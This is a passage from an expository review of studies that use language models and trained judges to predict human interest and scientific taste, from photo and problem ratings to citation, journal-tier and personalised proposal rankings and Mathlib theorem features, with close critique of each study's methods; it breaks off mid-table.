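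The team trained models on the ratings of stretches and tested them on the ratings of turns. They measured agreement with people using AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses. After fine-tuning, the instruction-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B both scored 0.514, up from about 0.36. GPT-4o scored 0.466 with a prompt that described the rating scale but gave no rated examples. The "base" versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which had no instruction training, fell to 0.159 and 0.234 after fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues think these base models had seen too few rating tasks. If so, pretraining on human text was not enough here without instruction training.

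The 0.514 is hard to interpret, partly because the test used a different kind of rating from training but did not hold out the conversations. Of the 260 conversations, 259 had ratings of stretches, which were used for training, and about 65 had ratings of turns, which were used for testing. Unless the team removed the overlap, which the paper does not mention, at most one test conversation was missing from the training set.

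The other is the scale itself. Random numbers centred on 2 scored 0.349, so guessing near the middle of the range accounts for much of the score. A constant guess of 2 would probably do better, because the average turn rating was 2.1, but Tan and colleagues do not report one. Message length was also the strongest single predictor of turn ratings in their linguistic analysis, with interest falling for very long messages, so a fine-tuned model could gain some agreement by tracking length.

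With only a few hundred labels, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used 48 stories that three experts had each judged on five aspects of creativity, giving 720 yes-or-no verdicts. They trained on about 576 verdicts and tested on the other 144, repeating this five times with a different test portion each time. Plain fine-tuned classifiers became less accurate as the models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, which the team attributes mainly to overfitting, where a model fits accidents of the training data. The paper's own method did much better, but it gives the classifier a score defined using the expert's written explanation of the verdict, and that explanation could reveal the verdict.

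### Asking a model directly

A developer can also skip training and prompt a language model to judge the outputs, sometimes with a few worked examples. This is attractive when labels are scarce, but the answers can depend heavily on how the developer asks. GPT-4o rated nearly every photograph as interesting when shown it alone, and favoured the second image when shown a pair. Without human labels, a developer can check whether the answers are consistent but not whether they agree with people's judgements. That agreement can be low, as the best of 19 models matched researchers on only 60% of the TASTE pairs.

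In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to choose which tasks a learning program, or agent, should practise in a simulated world. There are far more possible tasks than the agent has time to attempt. An established method favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. But the agent can keep making progress on trivial variations, such as slightly new arrangements of cutlery. Hand-written measures of novelty have a similar weakness, because an agent can score well on them with behaviour that differs only superficially. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models "already internalize human concepts of interestingness", because people write about what interests and bores them.

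OMNI tracks the agent's success on each task with a fast and a slow moving average. It measures learning progress by the gap between them, after some adjustments, and gives more practice to tasks with more progress. A language model receives a description of the world, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and examples of choosing interesting tasks. It then classifies the remaining tasks as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the practice weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones showed equal progress, this step would raise the interesting tasks' share of practice from 14% to over 99%.

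One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers themselves chose 15 tasks from the game as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that repeated the interesting ones, such as collecting some number of pieces of wood from two to ten, and 1,023 tasks that were far too hard. Agents learned better when GPT-3 chose the tasks than with random selection or learning progress alone. Because the boring tasks were repetitions, the model had to recognise repetition, which is much easier than choosing between two promising ideas.

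*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. The system starts from a few seed tasks and keeps an archive of tasks that agents have mastered or failed. It picks one at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and has a language model propose a new task that is learnable and interesting. A language model then writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. Before any training, a check compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it is not novel, surprising or worthwhile enough. An agent practises the tasks that pass.

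Faldor and colleagues judge each task again after proposing it because the proposing model can't process the whole archive at once, and because evaluating a solution is often easier for models than producing one. The second check can catch near-duplicates of archived tasks that the proposing model couldn't see. It is less likely to correct a mistaken idea of what people find interesting, because both steps rely on what language models learned from human text.

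### Eighteen contest problems

Mishra and colleagues compared language models directly with their 63 crowd participants, but on only 18 school-level problems. Eight came from American contests, eight were hand-written variants of those, and two were controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?". The variants were often close to the originals. In one pair, a boy counts backwards by sevens from 100, and the task is to find his tenth number in one version and his fifth in the other. Each participant saw the two controls and one version of each of the eight contest problems. They spent at least a minute on each of these ten problems and rated its interest and difficulty.

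Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages (an R² of 0.48 to 0.78), with models from the French company Mistral doing best. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that a perfect model of the crowd's shared opinion would reach about 0.92, so the best model was still below the ceiling. The split-half value for people was only 0.72 because it compares two half-sized groups, whose averages are noisier than the average of everyone used to judge the models.

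The small number of problems matters more. If all 18 were independent, the usual 95% interval for R² would run from about 0.50 to 0.91 for the best model and from about 0.11 to 0.77 for the worst. The variants are not independent, so the effective number of problems is even smaller. The results are therefore good evidence that models' ratings of interest partly agree with the crowd's, but poor evidence about which model is best. Including a plain addition sum among contest problems also makes a high correlation easier to get, since any sensible rater will put it near the bottom.

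The models matched the spread of human ratings much less well. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is how many points the ratings would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. If three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80 and a model answers 50 three times, the averages are equal but the distance is 20. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on average. Most models were between 15 and 22 points from the human ratings, including GPT-5 at 21.2.

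Only Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, came close to the human figure, with a distance of 12.4 at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At 0.3, Mistral's distance rose to 19.0, which suggests that much of its human-like variety came from random sampling.

Pooling several models' answers also helped. The best of the 4,083 possible combinations, three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3, had a distance of 9.07, and the improvement held when the team chose the combination using some problems and tested it on others. A pool can match the spread of human ratings even if none of its models resembles a particular kind of person.

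The models' ratings of interest and difficulty were also much more closely linked than people's. The R² between the two averaged 0.47 for individual people, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5 and 0.96 for o3, and only two of the twelve models fell below 0.80. Noise may explain part of the gap, since the human figure uses single ratings and the model figures probably use averages of repeated answers, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A filter built on such a model could easily favour hard problems over interesting ones.

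To compare people's and models' reasons for finding problems interesting, Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The contestants rated the importance of eleven factors, such as an elegant solution or a surprising result. Their answers for each factor ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers per factor, and only two Mistral models reproduced the human distributions well. The contestants also rated individual olympiad problems. The reasons they gave most often for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution without sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. The team could not compare models with contestants on individual problems because most problems had only one or two ratings.

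Finally, the researchers tested whether models could judge model-written problems. Three models wrote 30 problems each, and the researchers removed 12 invalid ones, all by Mistral 7B. Thirty new participants rated 24 of the remaining problems without knowing their source. Average interest was about 60 out of 100 for each model's problems. The highest correlation between a model's judgments and these ratings was only 0.34, which could be chance with 24 problems. Models that had matched people well on the human-written problems did no better than the others. The generated set had no question as dull as 28 + 13, which makes a high correlation harder to reach, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on applying the earlier figures to machine-written problems.

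### Human interest or average interest

These studies support the claim that models learn much of what people mean by "interesting" during pretraining. Without being given any ratings, language models predicted a substantial part of the crowd's average opinion of contest problems. On photographs where at least four of five workers agreed, GPT-4o chose the same image as the workers 73.8% of the time, while models built to predict aesthetics or popularity reached at most 69.6%. The models presumably learned what interests people from the human text and images in their training data.

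The studies also suggest that the models learned something closer to a typical opinion than to the full range of human opinions. The ranker trained on GPT-4o's choices predicted 84.8% of its further choices, while the ranker trained on workers' choices predicted 77.5% of theirs, so GPT-4o's preferences were more regular. They also followed conventional signs of appeal more closely than the workers' preferences did. The aesthetics model agreed with GPT-4o on 75.1% of pairs and with the workers on 68.3%, and the number of comments showed a similar gap. In its written explanations, GPT-4o often cited vibrant colours and action in images that workers did not prefer.

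Abdullahu and Grabner tried to get more varied judgements by telling GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and from a younger or older age group. For stereotyped pictures, such as a blue car and a pink flower, the answers changed with the stated gender. For everyday photographs, all eight personas gave identical answers on the 116 pairs that remained from an initial 500. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because pairs were excluded if GPT-4o's answer depended on the order of the images. The remaining pairs were probably those with the clearest preference, where a persona was least likely to change the answer.

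An average opinion can be enough for a first filter that removes outputs almost everyone would find boring, but it is less useful when readers differ. On pairs of photographs where the workers split three to two, GPT-4o agreed with the majority only 56.5% of the time. Most of that drop is weak evidence about GPT-4o's ability, since another five workers would often have reversed such a narrow majority. A better model of the average person could not do much better on these pairs, and a developer would need to know whose interest the filter should predict.

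## Borrowed judgements, and adapting them to one person

One reader can usually give only a few dozen judgements, which is too few to train a model from scratch. Other people's past decisions, such as which papers researchers cite or journal editors accept, are much more plentiful and can serve as proxy labels, which stand in for direct human judgements. A developer can train a model on these proxies to capture a general judgement, then correct the model with the reader's few direct labels. The correction only has to capture how this reader differs from the general judgement, so it should need fewer labels than training from scratch.

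### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, learned a general judgement from citations. Raw citation counts favour old papers and large fields, so they paired papers that had the same narrow subject category and similar publication dates. The papers came from a pool of 2.1 million posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024. They kept a pair if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations was therefore excluded, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

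The team then trained language models to pick the more cited paper. The trained model, called Scientific Judge, sees both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out some reasoning and answers A or B. The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each pair the model writes eight answers, and each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

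advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely, along with whatever reasoning led to them.

In the tests, a model had to pick the right paper in both orders of presentation. Guessing at random each time would succeed 25% of the time, and always picking the first paper would never succeed. This is why the smallest model scored only 5.3% before training, and part of its rise to 61.9% afterwards came from answering consistently across the two orders. The larger models' results better show what models learned from the citation labels. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba.

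| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, held-out papers from all fields | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, which is level with Scientific Judge given a margin of error of about two points. Training on the citation labels thus raised a small open model's score to that of a much larger general model.

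Training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of 2025 papers published after Qwen3-30B's release, so memory does not explain this result. But Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. The test therefore covers early citations, while the stated aim is to predict long-term impact.

The evidence on whether training carries over to new fields is mixed. Training Qwen3-30B on computer science alone raised its accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. The older Qwen2.5-32B reached about 82% overall either way. On biology preprints, Qwen3-30B judged only nine more pairs out of 160 correctly after training, which could be chance.

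The reviewers' scores come closest to a direct human judgement, but the test used very clear cases. The team removed papers on which reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept those in the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. The median rating gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. As with the clear pairs in TASTE, a model could score highly without being able to choose between two good submissions.

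### Training a generator on predicted citations

The team next used Scientific Judge as a reward model to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up study. Scientific Thinker wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 highly cited papers from early 2025. A small version of Scientific Judge compared each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

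The team tested the generator by having it propose ideas for 200 other papers, before and after training. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on each pair of ideas. The ideas from the trained 30B generator won 81.5% of the votes, and 83.0% when the source papers dated from after the training period.

The three evaluators were separate from the reward model, but they received the same prompt it had received during training, which was to say which of two papers has more citations. No person rated the ideas or carried one out. The win rates therefore show that the ideas improved by the standard of predicted citations. The panel's votes matched actual citations on 84.4% of Scientific Judge's benchmark pairs, but those were real papers, and no generator had optimised their abstracts to win such comparisons.

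In a control experiment, the reward model was a Qwen3-4B that had not been trained on the citation labels, and the 30B generator still won 73.0% of the votes, or 70.5% for later papers. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore came from training against a language model's existing judgement of what gets cited. Training the reward model on 720,000 citation-labelled pairs added between 8.5 and 12.5 points.

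### What else a citation count measures

Citations reflect significance but, like lists of notable theorems, they also reflect fashion, the size of a field and the authors' standing. Pairing papers within a subject category removes much of the effect of field size, but a single category can contain both topics that many researchers work on and topics that few do. In one published example, Scientific Judge correctly picks a paper on an algorithm for training language models over one on generating training data. Its reasoning includes the topic's relevance and "citation momentum". These are sensible grounds for forecasting citations, but momentum doesn't give a reader a reason to find an idea interesting.

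Scientific Judge does not see authors' names, but it might still recognise well-known groups by their topics and styles. Tong and colleagues tested this on 541 pairs of papers that shared a computer science academic as an author and came from the same quarter and subject category, and on another 245 pairs with similar embeddings. Training improved both Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points on each set, so neither the author's standing nor the broad topic explains the whole gain. Fashion within a topic could still explain some of it.

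Some important papers also attract few citations at first, while authors often cite useful but dull papers for routine reasons, as with the technical lemmas mentioned earlier. A model trained on citations would learn to undervalue those important papers and overvalue the dull ones.

*TastyBench*, an early-stage research update posted online, tested how well models could rank papers by how quickly they gather citations. It used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, all with at least 20 citations. Leading models of late 2025 compared short summaries of the papers in pairs, and the resulting ranking had little relation to their actual citation rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results. No human experts attempted the task, so the low scores do not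 show that the models were worse than people. The post also calls citations a flawed proxy.

The two sets of results are compatible. The first test of Scientific Judge used pairs of papers in which one had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. *TastyBench* compared papers on one topic that had all done reasonably well. A model could learn to spot papers that few people will cite and still be unable to rank the successful ones.

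### Predicting editors' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations arrive years after someone has to decide whether an idea deserves attention. They trained on editors' decisions instead. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, and each article's label was its journal's tier. They reduced every article to a short pitch containing the research question and theoretical framing, without methods, results, authors or journal. They then fine-tuned small language models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field and tested them on articles published after June 2025.

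Guessing would score 25%, since the four tiers are equally common. The best fine-tuned model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the team also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers.

| Who predicted the tier (management) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 11 leading language models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
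| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out pitches with tied votes, which were 31 of the 120 for the editors and board members.

These figures do not show that a small model has better taste than editors, because the task was to predict where an article had appeared. The editors who made the original decisions could also read the article's methods and results. The model was trained on 4,479 labelled management pitches, and all the management articles came from 19 journals, so it could have learned which topics and framings each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues reply that models without this training score near chance, although they have probably learned which journals are prestigious. But a model could learn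 a journal's rank without learning to recognise a typical pitch for it, and thousands of labelled examples could teach it to do that.

The general models also scored low partly because they placed the cut-offs between tiers poorly. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier. When models only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.0%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 to 84.3%. General models could therefore already order the pitches fairly well, and fine-tuning improved their ordering somewhat and their cut-offs a lot.

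Cut-offs go out of date. A Qwen3-30B model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer ones. The model trained on older articles predicted the top tier about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. Its training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may explain some of the drop.

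The fine-tuned models averaged 94.6% accuracy on the tenth of predictions in which they were most confident, so someone building a filter could act on those and send the rest to people. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning, roughly the method behind Scientific Judge, reached only 40.3% accuracy in management. Gong and colleagues suggest that such judgement is tacit, so models learn it better from examples than by reasoning in words. Their result comes from one training set-up on one task, so it does not show that citation models would also do better without reasoning.

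### How far to trust fifteen answers

A proxy gives the judgement of a whole community, and a particular reader may disagree with it. Suppose a general model gives novelty a weight of 0.3, but a model fitted only to one researcher's 15 comparisons gives it 0.9. Fifteen answers contain a lot of noise, so her true weight probably lies somewhere in between. Statisticians call the usual compromise shrinkage:

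personal estimate = (n / (n + k)) × own estimate + (k / (n + k)) × population estimate

Here n is the number of comparisons she has made, and k is the number of comparisons the population estimate counts as. With n = 15 and k = 30, the result is (1/3) × 0.9 + (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.5. With no comparisons it would be 0.3, the population prior, and with 150 it would be 0.8.

The right k depends on how much people differ. If the error in her own estimate has variance σ²/n, and true weights vary between people with variance τ², the best choice is k = σ²/τ². So k is large when people are much alike, which keeps the estimate near the population's, and small when they differ widely, so that a few answers can move the estimate a long way. A developer needs judgements from many people to know how much they differ.

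### A population weighting with a personal correction

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built a system of this kind for research proposals in quantum computing. A language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for every reader. To compare proposals A and B, the system subtracts B's scores from A's to get a list of six differences, x. It then computes

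U(x) = (w_pop + Δw) · x + rules

where w_pop holds the population's weights for the six criteria and Δw is the correction for one researcher. A positive U means that she should prefer A.

Suppose A scores two points higher on novelty, B scores two points higher on generality, and they tie on the rest. With population weights of 0.3 for novelty and 0.5 for generality, U = 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the population prefers B. If a researcher's corrections are +0.3 for novelty and −0.2 for generality, her weights are 0.6 and 0.3. Then U = 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and she prefers A.

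Fan and colleagues fit Δw by finding the values that best explain her choices while staying close to zero. This has the same effect as the shrinkage formula, although no single k applies to all six weights.

Weights cannot express a preference that depends on circumstances, such as liking novelty only when the proposal explains its mechanism in depth. The system handles these cases with conditional rules. If a rule subtracts 0.8 from the scores of highly novel proposals with little depth, and only A is such a proposal, U falls from 0.6 to −0.2 and the prediction changes to B. A language model suggests rules based on the choices that the weights still predict wrongly. To guard against coincidences, the system refits everything with each comparison left out in turn. With 15 comparisons, it accepts a rule only if the rule applies to at least five, corrects at least one error and causes none.

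### Learning from hindsight

The population weights need labels too, and quantum research has few public reviews. Fan and colleagues therefore started from published papers and had a language model rewrite each as a proposal, turning its results back into aims. Because the work was finished, they could use its results, citations and follow-up studies as evidence of its reception. Three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, read this evidence and voted on which of two proposals was the better direction. No people voted, so the "population" is a panel of models interpreting how researchers responded.

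A new proposal has no later evidence, so the finished system cannot depend on it. The training procedure, privileged hindsight distillation, uses the evidence to improve the instructions that the system follows:

1. A "student" model scores or compares proposals using only the proposals and earlier literature.
2. A program compares its answers with reference answers based on hindsight and collects the mistakes.
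3. A "teacher" model reads the mistakes and the later evidence, then writes general advice that the student could apply to a proposal alone.
4. A screening step rejects advice that reveals outcomes, and the system keeps the rest only if it improves results on other proposals.

For instance, the student kept giving top novelty scores to new arrangements of known techniques. Under the accepted advice, these get a 2, and only a new basic technique or formal object gets a 3. On a proposal rewritten from the paper *Quantum Hamiltonian Descent*, the student then lowered its novelty score from 3 to 2, which matched the reference. It also lowered its generality score from a correct 3 to an incorrect 2, apparently because it applied another piece of advice too broadly. Its average error on that proposal still dropped from 0.67 to 0.50 points.

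With GPT-5.5 as the student, the procedure raised agreement with the panel on pairs of proposals from 66.7% to 83.3%. GPT-5.5 was also one of the three panel members, so some of this agreement is with its own judgements. It may also have memorised the original papers during pretraining.

A test with a smaller student isolated the effect of hindsight. Agreement was 56.7% without the procedure, 53.3% when the teacher could not see later evidence and 66.7% when it could. All the published agreement figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test of only about 30 pairs. The gain from hindsight would then be four pairs.

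### Seven researchers

Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each judged 25 pairs of proposals in one sitting. The system learned from 15 of each researcher's comparisons and predicted the other 10. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the two proposals in either order. A choice made with 90% confidence had four times the weight of one made with 60%.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
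| GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Best method that writes notes about the researcher (CIPHER) | 0.524 |
| Best rival that trains a preference model (FSPO) | 0.642 |
| Population weights and rules, no personal correction | 0.680 |
| With personal weights | 0.679 |
| With personal weights and rules | 0.693 |
| Personal correction, starting from random population weights | 0.670 |
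| Personal correction, starting from Scientific Judge | 0.644 |

The full system did best, but the personal correction raised the score by only 0.013, or about one of the 70 test comparisons. A score near 0.69 has a margin of error of at least 0.11 either way, so the data cannot reliably separate the last six rows. The random start even scored higher than Scientific Judge. That comparison may be unfair to Scientific Judge, because Fan and colleagues reduced its output to a few fixed probabilities, such as 0.75 when it chose the same proposal in both orders.

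Some of the large gap between this system and direct prompting reflects consistency rather than knowledge of the researcher. Swapping A and B only reverses the sign of U, so the system's answers are always consistent, and random guessing would score about 0.5. A prompted model can give contradictory answers when the order changes, and independent guesses in each order would score about 0.25.

Personal comparisons helped more when the starting point was weaker. With a smaller language model, the score was 0.538 before any personal comparisons, 0.648 after 13 and 0.613 after 15. This is expected under shrinkage, since a good prior leaves less to correct, but the rise from 0.538 to 0.613 amounts to only about five comparisons.

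In a second study, 20 researchers in several fields used a website that suggested research directions. The study compared the personalised system with GPT-5.5, which had the same record of each user's activity in its prompt. When the two recommended different proposals, the site showed both side by side without labels. Each proposal scored from 0 if the user ignored it to 3 if the user adopted it. The personalised system scored higher in 68.4% of the pairs in which the scores differed, and averaged 0.125 points more than GPT-5.5 across all pairs.

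These users gave at most six preferences in a sitting and twelve in total. With k = 30, six preferences would give a user's own estimate only a sixth of the weight. The advantage could therefore have come mostly from the population weights, which GPT-5.5 lacked. A comparison with the uncorrected population ranking would have shown how much the users' own preferences added.

### When averaging hides a disagreement

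Averaging over people works well if they share an opinion but express it noisily. The editors and board members in management rarely put a pitch in the same tier (kappa 0.047, where 0 is chance), but they agreed more on the order of the pitches (alpha 0.307). They disagreed partly because they set the boundaries between tiers differently, which a combined ranking can safely ignore.

Shrinking estimates towards the population average works badly if people want opposite things. Suppose half of a field seeks novelty, with a weight of 0.9, and half distrusts it, with a weight of −0.3. The population weight is then 0.3, which matches neither group. After 15 comparisons with k = 30, shrinkage gives a typical novelty-seeker a weight of 0.5, which at least has the right sign. It gives a typical sceptic (1/3) × (−0.3) + (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.1, so the model wrongly predicts that she favours novelty. Her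 estimated weight becomes negative only after more than 30 comparisons.

A prior with two groups would do better here. When two proposals differ only in novelty, by two points, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that novelty-seekers choose the more novel one 86% of the time and sceptics 35%. Over 15 such pairs, novelty-seekers would choose it about 13 times and sceptics about 5, which is usually enough to tell which group someone belongs to.

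Whether the disagreement should count depends on what the filter is for. Tong and colleagues cite David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Such a standard suits significance, which concerns a whole field, but it suits interest less well, because a filter for one reader fails if it shows her things that the field likes and she does not.

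Fan and colleagues describe two of their researchers who judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. A model that gives both researchers the same answer must be wrong about one of them on each of those five pairs, so it can predict at most 15 of the 20 choices correctly. The population model predicted 11 correctly. The personalised models predicted 14, and all of the improvement came from the pairs on which the two disagreed. Accuracy rose from 4 out of 10 to 8 for one researcher and fell from 7 to 6 for the other.

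This is suggestive, but two people choosing at random would also disagree on about five pairs out of ten. If the choices were random, a model would still get 14 or more of the 20 right about 6% of the time. The team also picked this pair of researchers as an illustration. Asking both researchers to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would be a better test, because if each repeated her earlier choices, their disagreement would reflect a real difference in judgement.

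## Does the judgement carry over to outputs unlike the labelled ones?

Population weights and personal corrections both come from judgements of existing work, but a generator can produce work of a kind that nobody has judged. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that no model can predict what people will find interesting in such work. Quaresma and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that seems to support his claim. Gangloff tested learned judgements on theorems and found that they carry over to some new settings but fail in others.

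### Wolfram's argument

Wolfram, a physicist who develops mathematical software, imagines a neural network trained on the few million theorems in the mathematical literature. A program could list new theorems mechanically, and the network could rate how plausible it is that mathematicians would publish each one. He expects such a network to favour "more of the same", accepting mainstream results and rejecting surprising ones as a cautious peer reviewer would.

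He also argues that the answer does not exist yet. People often can't appreciate a truly new result until they have learned a new concept, and which concepts they learn is partly arbitrary. Suppose a generator makes an image unlike anything familiar. A brain scan might show whether a viewer finds it interesting, but the signal would change if such images became popular and people learned to see them as art.

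Wolfram considers the objection that a model with enough knowledge of psychology and society could predict what people will come to like. His reply relies on what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that there is no faster way to find a process's outcome than to work through every step. If human culture develops this way, people cannot know what they will like in the future until that time comes.

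This reply rules out complete prediction, but a filter can work with much less. Wolfram holds that irreducible processes always contain pockets of regularity, and he expects machine learning to do well where a roughly right answer is enough, such as in picking out candidates for further study. He also accepts that language models can find gaps in existing work, such as a phenomenon studied in one system but not another. He adds in his closing notes that better engineering could change his overall conclusions. Wolfram's *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026) gives an example of the filtering problem at his own institute, a batch of mostly AI-written material that takes a lot of effort to read, with some of it interesting and some useless.

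Whether a model finds only outputs like the labelled ones depends on what it has learned. If it has learned which topics mathematicians publish on, it will reject new topics, but if it has learned that mathematicians single out short statements with deep proofs, it can apply this to a topic that was not in the labelled examples.

### The theorems of logic that have names

Wolfram's own work contains an example of such a structural pattern. For *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he listed the theorems of basic logic in order of increasing complexity and marked the 14 that textbooks typically name, such as the commutative laws ("p and q" is equivalent to "q and p") and the law of double negation. The only theorems that do not follow from simpler ones earlier in the list are 13 of the 14 named theorems. The remaining named theorem, the second distributive law at position 2,814, does follow from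 earlier theorems, but only by a long proof.

A program could therefore have picked out almost all the named theorems in this small field without any human labels. But Wolfram points out a serious limit of the rule. A finite set of axioms implies every theorem, so once the list contains enough theorems to derive all the others, the rule stops marking new ones. When he wrote logic using only the operation Nand ("not both"), the rule marked six theorems, the last at position 539, and would never mark another. He therefore suggests that a theorem may also be interesting if it follows from simpler ones only by a long proof. This is close to ranking theorems by the ratio of proof length to statement length, one of the measures Gangloff later tested.

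Wolfram finds no similar rule for the choice of axioms. Many other axiom systems share whatever general properties the traditional ones have, so he concludes that mathematicians use the traditional ones for historical reasons. The logic example therefore suggests that structure can predict which results people value within a subject they already study, but it gives no reason to think that structure can predict which subject they will take up next.

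### What the undecidability result rules out

Quaresma and colleagues' proof uses Rice's theorem, introduced in the first section, which covers only non-trivial properties, those that some sets of theorems have and others lack. The property in their proof is containing something interesting. They show that it is non-trivial by describing a set with a single interesting theorem, which has the property, and a set with only tautologies, which doesn't. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the property holds.

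A filter is given a finished theorem, so it doesn't have to predict what an arbitrary program will do. It also doesn't have to be right every time, and Rice's theorem doesn't limit how often a fallible test can be right about the theorems that people and machines actually produce.

Quaresma and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more strongly, as if no deterministic program could find interesting theorems, but their own proof relies on the existence of a program that recognises one. They accept that programs guided by rules of thumb might find some, and they planned to survey experts to learn which rules to use. According to Gangloff, a survey that two of them published in 2026 identified six dimensions of interest in geometric theorems: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. A theorem's text contains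 little about its history or usefulness, so experiments are needed to find out how well a filter can judge interest from the text alone.

### Three ways of singling out a theorem

Gangloff's main experiment uses three labels from Mathlib, the library of mathematics in Lean, each left by a different group:

- **Marked:** the contributors who documented a file name the theorem among its main results.
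- **Listed:** the theorem appears in at least one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib. Two cover famous theorems, one gives an overview of the library and one follows an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named:** the theorem's documentation calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

For any two labels, only 3% to 10% of the theorems with at least one of them have both. The named label is also noisy, because the program that searched for names also caught phrases like "Auxiliary lemma". Gangloff's conclusions about Mathlib still held when he kept only the 1,098 of 1,684 theorems that were named after a person.

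He treats these selections as evidence of interest by assuming that a group is more likely to single out theorems it finds more interesting. This is only roughly true. As in other positive-unlabelled data, some interesting results, such as a lemma buried in a long proof, are unlabelled because people overlooked them. People also single out some results for reasons other than interest. A result is usually named after whoever proved it first, even if a later version is better, and a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach.

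Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different labels, so a pattern common to all three groups probably doesn't come from any one distortion. But comparing the groups wouldn't reveal a distortion that affects all three. For example, all three might favour the end points of long developments because so much work went into them, whether or not readers find them interesting.

### Features, weights and the language-model judge

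He describes each theorem by 15 features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved it. Features of the statement include its length, its number of hypotheses, how different it is from earlier results in the library, and its surprisal (how improbable its text is according to a language model). Features of the proof include its length relative to the statement's and its height (the length of the longest chain of earlier results it rests on).

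Another proof feature measures how widely a theorem draws on different subfields. If p_k is the share of the results it uses that come from subfield k, the feature is the entropy

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

H is 0 if they all come from algebra, 1 if half come from algebra and half from topology, and 2 if they come equally from four subfields.

Gangloff converts each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so a proof counts as long only by comparison with others in the same area. He then fits a logistic regression for each label:

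P(singled out) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w · φ)))

Here φ is the list of percentiles and w is the list of weights. The constant b reflects how often the group singles anything out, and it does not affect the ranking. He always tests the weights on files he left out of the fitting, because theorems in the same file tend to resemble one another.

The table gives the AUROC within subfields for each label. The judge is the language model described in the first section.

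| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
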